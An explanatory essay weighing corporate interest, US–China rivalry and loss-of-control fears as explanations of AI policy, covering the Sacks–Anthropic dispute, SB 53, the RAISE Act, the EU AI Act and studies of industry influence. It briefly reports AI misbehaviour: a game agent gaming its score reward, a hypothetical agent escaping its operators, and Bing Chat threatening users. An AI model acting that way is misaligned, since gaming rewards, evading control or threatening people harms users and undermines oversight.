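# Corporate interest, national rivalry or fear of losing control: rival explanations of AI policy and the evidence on the risks

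## What are the three accounts of AI policy, and what would show each to be right?

AI policy consists of the laws, orders and informal agreements that governments use to promote or restrain artificial intelligence. Much of the current argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are usually those trained with the most computing power. Several developers hope to then build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and possibly superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

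People disagree about why governments adopt the AI rules they do. Some say the rules serve large AI companies. Others say they serve national rivalry, above all between the United States and China. A third group says they respond to a real danger that people will lose control of AI. All three views came up in one public quarrel in October 2025.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

The debate began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and then its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called current AI systems "a real and mysterious creature" and said that he was "deeply afraid". He argued that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and that they behave strangely when those goals do not quite fit what people want. He added that they had begun to write some of the code used to train their successors.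 Clark wanted the public to force companies to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and about systems that go wrong.

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, quoted Clark's essay in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Lee (2025) reported in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

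The attack came two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, a state law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back the bill before it passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had supported a state law only because Congress had made no progress on a federal one, and he compared the disclosures to the labels on food and medicine.

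Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. Startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, he wrote, so damaging them made no sense. He said he would rather have one national standard, but he had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have put nothing in their place. The ban was an attempt at pre-emption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state law, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

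In the same week, Sacks also said that the United States was in an "AI race" and that only China could beat it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sacks thought a patchwork of state rules could make the country lose. Amodei agreed that the United States should keep its lead, but he wrote that the real risk was filling Chinese data centres with American chips that China cannot make for itself.

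### The accounts in plain words

Sacks's charge is a version of the corporate-interest account, in which AI rules take the shape they do because large AI companies gain from them. Companies can gain from strict rules or weak ones. In capture through strict rules, established companies benefit because burdensome requirements keep competitors out. Sacks made this argument again in late 2026, when Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments and other duties. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that the costs are fixed ones "that big labs can absorb". In capture through weak rules, companies benefit by preventing, delaying or softening regulation. On this version, the ten-year ban on state laws would have been the suspicious outcome in October 2025, had it passed.

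The rivalry account explains AI policy mainly by the government's own strategic aims. Its usual premise is the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to build AGI first and that the winner gains decisive power. Two different policies can follow from this premise. One is to lift rules at home so that domestic companies move faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this policy, that a country must give up safety oversight to win. The other is to slow the rival with export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. Sacks was arguing for the first policy and Amodei for the second, but both appealed to the same race.

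Clark's speech presents the loss-of-control account, in which governments regulate because AI systems may come to act outside human control in a way that people cannot readily reverse. Official definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be to count. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI agent that escapes its operators for a weekend might meet the European definition but would not meet the report's.

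Writers often conflate loss of control with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Either can occur without the other. Clark recalls a program that he and Amodei worked with at OpenAI in 2016, which was learning to play a boat-racing video game. Its reward was the score, so it kept driving the boat through the same high-scoring barrel, setting the boat on fire each time, and never finished the race. The program was clearly misaligned, but anyone could have stopped it by closing the game. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control in many ways that don't involve misalignment, and that much of the literature never explains what being in control would consist of.

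### When does influence become capture?

"Regulatory capture" is easier to allege than to show. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for it: a policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that legislators wrote without help from industry fails this test, as does a good law that companies lobbied for. On this view, some industry participation is desirable, because companies know things about their own systems that regulators need to know.

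Most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI mean only capture through strict rules. That idea goes back to a 1971 model by the economist George Stigler, in which firms already in a market welcome licences and similar burdens because newcomers cannot meet them. Wei and colleagues also count weakened or missing rules as capture, and most of the policy experts they interviewed worried more about these than about strict rules.

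On this test, SB 53 clearly shows industry influence, because Anthropic says that it helped to shape the exemption, but the harm is much harder to find. The law's main duty falls on companies of Anthropic's size and larger, and a startup with $50 million in revenue is exempt. Sacks could reply that one state law leads to fifty, and that a small company will eventually have to deal with all of them. That would be a real burden, but it is a prediction about other laws. A company can also gain from a rule that requires everyone to do what it already does, which one of the interviewed experts mentioned as a motive. An exemption for small firms does not rule this out, since Anthropic's most important rivals are large.

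The first half of the test will always be disputed, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Someone who thinks frontier AI is about as dangerous as ordinary software will see almost any safety duty as a burden with no benefit, and will take any lobbying for it as proof of capture. Someone who expects a catastrophe will consider the same duty good policy, even knowing about the lobbying.

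Accusers have interests as well. Wei and colleagues doubt that companies are sincere in some of the accusations of capture that suit them. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* raised a similar doubt about Sacks, whose firm Craft Ventures had that July financed a startup making AI tools for federal contractors. Sacks and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings. The interests of Craft Ventures and Anthropic do not show that Sacks was wrong about Anthropic or that Clark was wrong about AI.

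### Why a rule exists and whether the danger is real

People who argue about AI policy often confuse the question of why a government adopted a policy with the question of whether the danger its defenders cite is real. Evidence about one is usually poor evidence about the other.

A policy can have effects that its supporters did not seek. A company might lobby for compulsory safety tests because it knows that its smaller rivals cannot pay for them, but the tests would still reduce the danger if untested models are dangerous. Legislators with no ties to the industry might require every developer to buy an expensive audit because they fear an accident, and this could leave the market to two or three firms.

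The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known description of how groups with different motives come to support the same rule. In the late 1970s he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to oppose them, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explained this by comparison with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they had no legal competition for one day a week. Regulators were also content because the laws were easy to administer. The two groups need never have met, since such partners may work together explicitly or only implicitly, according to a later account from the Cato Institute.

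In AI, safety advocates are usually cast as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. Yandle's theory fits the other side equally well. Officials who sincerely fear China can supply the moral case for deregulation, while companies that want fewer obligations benefit. Abiri comes close to saying this, arguing that the race argument survives because it suits technology companies and politicians. Yandle thought such alliances do best when they can draw on a widely shared public concern, and both loss of control and Chinese power are concerns of that kind.

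A bootlegger's profits don't show whether drink is harmful; that takes evidence about drinkers. Sacks makes a separate claim about the danger of AI. In September 2026 he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). That claim needs evidence about AI systems, which Anthropic's lobbying does not provide. The media scholar Dave Karpf, who comes from the opposite political side, also keeps the questions separate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objected to letting the industry police itself. He was responding to Amodei's call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development.

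Motive and effect are separate questions for rivalry too. A government may loosen its rules solely out of concern for national security and be wrong about the effect. Abiri accepts that the security motive is sincere but concludes that deregulation would not make a country safer, partly because technical leads vanish within months.

### What each account predicts

The content of rules is easier to observe than the motives behind them, and the three accounts, at least in their pure forms, imply different rules. Exemptions are a good place to look for these differences. They can depend on revenue, as in SB 53, or on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. They can also cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify.

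| Account | Who supports a rule | Who is exempt | How it treats rivals abroad | What happens after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate interest, strict rules | Large AI companies; startups and open-weight developers object | Few small firms; large companies already comply | Foreign competitors meet the same barriers | Large companies propose licences that few others could get |
| Corporate interest, weak rules | Companies favour voluntary pledges and fight binding duties | The companies that lobbied, through high thresholds and carve-outs | Companies cite China against regulation but resist limits on their own sales | Delay, new pledges, and duties that fall on users instead of developers |
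| National rivalry | Security officials and politicians worried about China, whatever companies want | Domestic developers, and military uses above all | Export controls and bans; few shared rules | Security against theft and spying tightens; development keeps its speed |
| Loss of control | Safety researchers and worried officials, with or without companies | Less capable models, whoever makes them | Offers of common limits that each side can check | Duties tighten on the most capable models, including those of the largest companies |

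The column on support is the weakest evidence of the four. Yandle's point was that sincere and self-interested people support the same side, so Anthropic's backing of SB 53 fits two rows of the table. Opposition can be stronger evidence. When a government imposes a costly duty on companies that fought it, corporate interest is a poor explanation, unless other companies pushed for the duty.

How a policy treats rivals must also be interpreted carefully, because one person can hold two of the accounts at once. Amodei, for example, wants both safety laws at home and chip controls against China. If a chip control costs American sellers a great deal of money, that is evidence against the idea that they wrote the policy. But the officials behind it could have feared either a Chinese victory or an uncontrolled AI built in China.

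Incidents make a better test, since nobody times them to suit a bill. But companies can also act in anticipation of an incident. Clark said that openness now could help AI avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that befell nuclear power. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident, because they would fear a backlash from the public and regulators. A company with that fear might support modest rules and careful testing purely out of self-interest, and outsiders would see much the same behavior from a company that feared its own models. One proposal that would help distinguish the two is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company, who could check whether its private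 warnings match its public ones.

### The matching risks

Each account has its own danger. For corporate interest, it is entrenched private power, with a few companies controlling a technology everyone depends on and having enough influence to keep that control. For national rivalry, it is conflict between states, up to and including war. For fear of losing control, it is the actual loss of control over AI.

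A danger can be real even if it doesn't explain the policy. China and the United States could fight over AI even if company lobbyists had written every American AI law. The dangers can also make one another more likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists competition between developers or states as a risk in its own right, because those who are racing are more likely to release unsafe systems, and one of its experts added that race pressure increases lobbying for deregulation. A policy that began because of national rivalry could therefore make loss of control more likely while companies profit.

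Governments have to act before they know how large the risks are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Probabilities for the coming decades therefore rely heavily on judgement. Some come from AI researchers and some from superforecasters, people who have made accurate forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. Most of those questions were resolved within a few years, so this record is weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast the 2040s.

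## How could safety rules for advanced AI protect large companies?

Sacks's charge against Anthropic depends on the economic claim that strict safety rules hurt small AI companies more than large ones. Economists have studied this effect in other industries for more than fifty years. Whether it appears in AI depends mostly on who has to obey the rules, which the laws specify.

### Why a company might want regulation

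In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit. He asked why a powerful industry would seek rules from the government instead of money. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the companies already there. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and noted that the federal airline board had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

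One of Stigler's case studies resembles the argument about AI safety. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which damaged roads and took business from the railways. Stigler compared the limits across states and found that they were stricter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. They were also looser where more of the roads had good surfaces, as one would expect if legislators cared about the roads. The same rule served both the railways and the public, and one cannot tell from Stigler's figures which of them legislators had in mind.

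Stigler probably claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after his paper, lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, holds the milder view that a regulation can favour large firms and still do more good than harm. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up. AI safety rules could easily be of this kind, so a critic who shows that they favour large companies still has to weigh that drawback against the benefits.

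### Raising rivals' costs

The economics paper *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a leading company can profit from a burden on its whole industry. A company that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money while it waits for them to fail. If it can raise their costs instead, they produce less straight away, and it can charge more or sell more even if none of them closes. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the leader almost nothing.

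Their model gives a condition for when this pays. Suppose a rule adds M dollars to what rivals spend on each extra unit they sell, and A dollars to the leader's average cost. If the leader keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

M ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r))

where s is the leader's share of the market, e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which rivals then increase their output. The leader gains if the price rises by more than A. With half the market and with e and r both equal to 1, the price rises by a third of M. A rule that costs rivals $3 a unit would then benefit the leader as long as it costs the leader less than $1 a unit.

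AI safety duties mostly impose fixed costs, because a company writes a safety plan once, however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals’ fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does not change what a rival spends to serve one more customer, so it gives remaining rivals no reason to raise their prices. The leader gains only if the cost is large enough, compared with rivals' budgets, to drive some out or stop others from starting.

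### How heavy is the burden?

Suppose complying with a safety law costs a company $2 million. That is 0.2% of the training budget for a company that spends $1 billion on training its models, but 20% for one that spends $10 million, which could decide whether the smaller company enters the market. But if the law applies only above a threshold that the smaller company does not reach, that company pays nothing and the larger one is at a slight disadvantage.

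Real costs are harder to estimate, and the texts of the California and New York laws give no figures. In 2021, the European Commission estimated costs for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. It expected the proposed requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to a system costing about €170,000, and compliance checks to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these additions come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. A frontier developer would pay for quite different work, such as testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the European figures are a poor guide to its costs.

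California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and applies them only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

### Who has to comply?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases AI developers' duties on computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts as "large" if it and any companies under the same control had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections.

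The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It exempts universities doing academic research and makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. The revenue threshold was added late. The original version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The switch to revenue left fewer companies with the heaviest duties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

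A developer that has raised billions from investors but sells very little could have faced those duties under the old test but escapes them under the new one. Such developers are among the most likely to challenge today's leading companies, so a wish to protect those leaders doesn't explain the change well. Neither does concern for safety, because low sales don't make a developer's model less dangerous.

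The European Union's AI Act applies to much smaller models. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the EU's guidance counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. That is about enough to train a model with one billion parameters, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the European Commission includes loss of control among the risks they must assess and reduce. Article 51 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that a model is in this class if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and sets no revenue threshold.

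| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for heavier ones |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Duties for companies below the top tier | Short report on each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Short report on each model, incident reports | Information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy |

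### What happens as training gets cheaper?

A fixed compute threshold may protect small companies only for a while. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and that the price of computing halves every two years. After six years the same run would cost $12.5 million, and the small company in the earlier example could almost afford one. Even at the starting price, a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost only $10 million, so in Europe that company could already face the heavier duties.

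Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. New methods can also make the count an outdated measure. Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from a further stage of training. The California and New York laws partly address this by including later training in the total. Still, a fixed threshold could become too strict for small firms while also missing dangerous models.

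Legislators foresaw some of this. The European Commission can amend the EU thresholds without a new law, and a recital that Mishcon de Reya also reproduces calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to pass them. Ball would rather regulate companies than models, because companies change less quickly. The $500 million threshold partly does this.

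### Open-weight developers

Some rules could put open-weight developers at a disadvantage whatever their size. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer often cannot monitor them, and Ball points out that they can frequently remove its safeguards with very little computing power. A law requiring every developer to monitor use would cost closed companies little, since many already do so, but it could make open release impossible. This would be an extreme case of Salop and Scheffman's product standard.

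SB 53 requires large developers to describe their precautions and follow them, but largely lets them choose what those precautions are. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties if they meet certain conditions, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Small companies that adapt someone else's model have some protection too. In the EU they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In California, a startup that makes small changes to a huge open-weight model probably isn't covered. The law counts a model's original training towards its total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

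### What happened under Europe's privacy law

AI safety laws are too new to have measurable effects on competition. The closest well-studied comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applied to small companies as well as large ones.

Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Their model of the app market implied that, in the long run, consumers would gain about a third less from apps than they would have without the law, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

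Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar tasks before and after enforcement began. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

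These results show that a well-meant law can favour large companies, but the numbers are a poor guide to the effects of AI rules. The GDPR reached millions of businesses, many of them tiny, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large ones. The GDPR also restricted what companies could do with personal data, which many apps and vendors depended on for their income. Some of the losses therefore came from companies losing their business model, which a duty to publish safety plans would not cause. The EU's AI Act is more like the GDPR than SB 53 is, because its basic duties reach much smaller developers.

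Exemptions might not remove the danger seen in the vendor study, where small vendors lost business because websites decided to stop using them. A hospital or a bank might likewise prefer an AI supplier with a published safety framework, even if the law does not require one from a smaller competitor. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them the extra burden. They could be right, for example, if customers expect a safety framework from them anyway.

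### Is AI unusually easy to capture?

Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that very few writers have warned about it. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, whereas Wei and colleagues ask whether the public loses. Metcalf starts from the fact that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation, which is the sort of broad moral support that Yandle's bootleggers relied on. He wants legislators to be more cautious and criticises several remedies that others have proposed.

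The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a similar argument about technology law in general in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that a badly designed law gives large benefits to a few companies and spreads its costs over everyone else, so those companies have much more reason to lobby. He expects firms like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would mostly rely on existing law about fraud, contracts and harm.

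SB 53 gives this worry some support. According to its opening findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law then made the practice compulsory, so the leaders had done much of the work before any later competitor had to start. However, SB 53 is a poor barrier to competitors because each company writes its own framework, and a newcomer does not have to copy an expensive one. This flexibility also leaves the law more open to the opposite complaint, that its rules are too weak to change what companies do.

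Amodei responded in August 2026, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as leading to regulatory capture, while people outside their circle see it as a limit on corporate power that helps "ordinary people". He thought both views were too simple because the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power that models need. He considered open-weight models only a partial remedy, since people need computing power to train and run those too.

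Sacks replied that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, which would hold the United States back in its competition with China. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, but "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

Compulsory approval could well harm small companies, which have less money to live on while they wait. But SB 53 has no approval step, and a developer may publish its report the day it releases the model. New York's law comes slightly closer to requiring approval, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The filing mostly covers the company's ownership and contact details, though.

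Kahn agreed with Amodei on this point and compared AI with restaurants. Big chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is limited because frontier AI has so few competitors that losing even one would matter. But a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably afford the paperwork too. Kahn also cited a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, 130 times the $500 million threshold. A competitor could become a substantial business before taking on the duties Anthropic already has.

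If the legislature funds it, SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. The cluster would help with the cause of concentration that Amodei named, and legislators trying to shield the leading companies would have little reason to include it.

The exemptions for small companies may not last. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Ball expects any capability that is expensive now to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If dangerous capabilities follow that pattern, legislators who want to prevent a catastrophe will have to extend the duties to small companies, which would then face the kind of burden they now avoid.

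## What have studies of industry influence on AI policy found?

The text of a law can show who stands to gain from it, but not who shaped it. Since 2024, researchers have looked for industry influence on AI policy by interviewing experts, coding news articles, and analysing public comments and Senate hearings. They have found a great deal of influence, mostly in favour of weaker rules or no rules at all. None of these studies shows that industry influence changed a particular rule.

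### How experts think companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interview sessions in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who work on AI policy. They showed the experts a list of ways industries influence governments and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider, came up in 15 sessions. Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and jobs, came up in 10.

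The examples of agenda-setting were fairly ordinary. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, held workshops on which risks deserved attention, and published voluntary safety policies that regulators might take as a starting point. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials do.

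Industry also has more people to make its case. According to advocacy groups' figures quoted by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry.

The experts mentioned the use of strict rules to hurt competitors in only three sessions, and two of those experts doubted that it applied to AI. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to keep rivals out through regulation because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Anthropic's revenue shows that this reason no longer applies. The other, an economist, said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already kept most newcomers out, as it still does.

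Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. In early 2024 there was little regulation to capture, because no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules made for such systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came later, so the interviews are poor evidence about industry's influence on either law.

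Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so no developer could give its side. They also showed the experts a list of methods, which probably prompted some of the answers. The counts measure how many experts had noticed a method, not how well it works.

### Counting capture in the news

In June 2026 Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published a longer list of 27 methods, or "mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to hype and "ethics washing". They looked for these in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

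The coders judged that about half of the articles also contained a justification for capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to national interest came third and included warnings about "falling behind" in an AI race.

Birhane and colleagues counted 249 reported instances of companies and governments doing certain things, but did not check what then happened to any rule. A failed lobbying campaign would therefore count the same as a successful one. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Some of the instances are problems of enforcement rather than attempts to influence policy. One of the largest categories, for example, covers companies that ignore or stretch existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

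The total also depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. And the categories were hard to apply. Two people coded each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had none in common. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, but another team could easily have reached a different total.

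Birhane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an "emergency", which goes well beyond what their counts can support. The label "national interest" is particularly difficult to interpret, because an official who sincerely fears China will use much the same words as a lobbyist who mentions China only because it helps their case, and a coder reading a news report cannot tell them apart. The articles are better evidence of which arguments people were making against regulation than of who believed them.

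### Who gives officials their evidence?

Another worry is "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions by sending regulators large amounts of complex technical material. US federal agencies usually have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finishing it, so the comments are a good place to look for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined comments on 40 federal "dockets", the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. The study began with 13,698 comments, removed very short ones and copies from mass campaigns, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

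Businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

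That seems right as far as it goes, but there are several reasons not to take it much further:

- Trade associations usually speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' own rate. Companies may simply leave that work to their associations.
- A company can tell a regulator how its own system works without citing anything. This is the knowledge that officials most lack, and a count of citations misses it.
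- Comparing comments of equal length leaves out sheer volume, which is part of the original worry. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group.
- Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and congressional testimony.

Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. They expected businesses to do this most, but found no reliable difference between businesses and other organisations. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, made 55% of the self-citations. If self-citation narrows the evidence that regulators see, civil society groups contribute to this as well as businesses.

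The study cannot show whether any of this evidence changed a rule, since many of the dockets have not led to regulation. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues summarise research by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court and frequently cite well-resourced groups whose requests they reject. An agency's citation of a company's comment is therefore weak evidence that the company got what it asked for.

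Industry may also influence research before anyone cites it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Companies also decide what to reveal about their failures. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

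Their most pointed example is an article in which 17 researchers called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" and argued that far-reaching regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI businesses. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

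Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence about AI's risks with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for more research, which delayed regulation for years. They want governments to start with rules that produce such evidence. Such rules are a reasonable answer to missing evidence, but the comparison with tobacco doesn't show that today's calls are insincere. As they acknowledge, the people making these calls are a diverse group. It includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who object to basing policy on speculative estimates of risk.

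Tran and colleagues see a conflict between industry's calls for evidence-based policy and the small amount of evidence in businesses' own comments. However, the study's business category includes more than AI developers, so the figures do not show how much evidence the companies making those calls supplied.

### What did senators hear?

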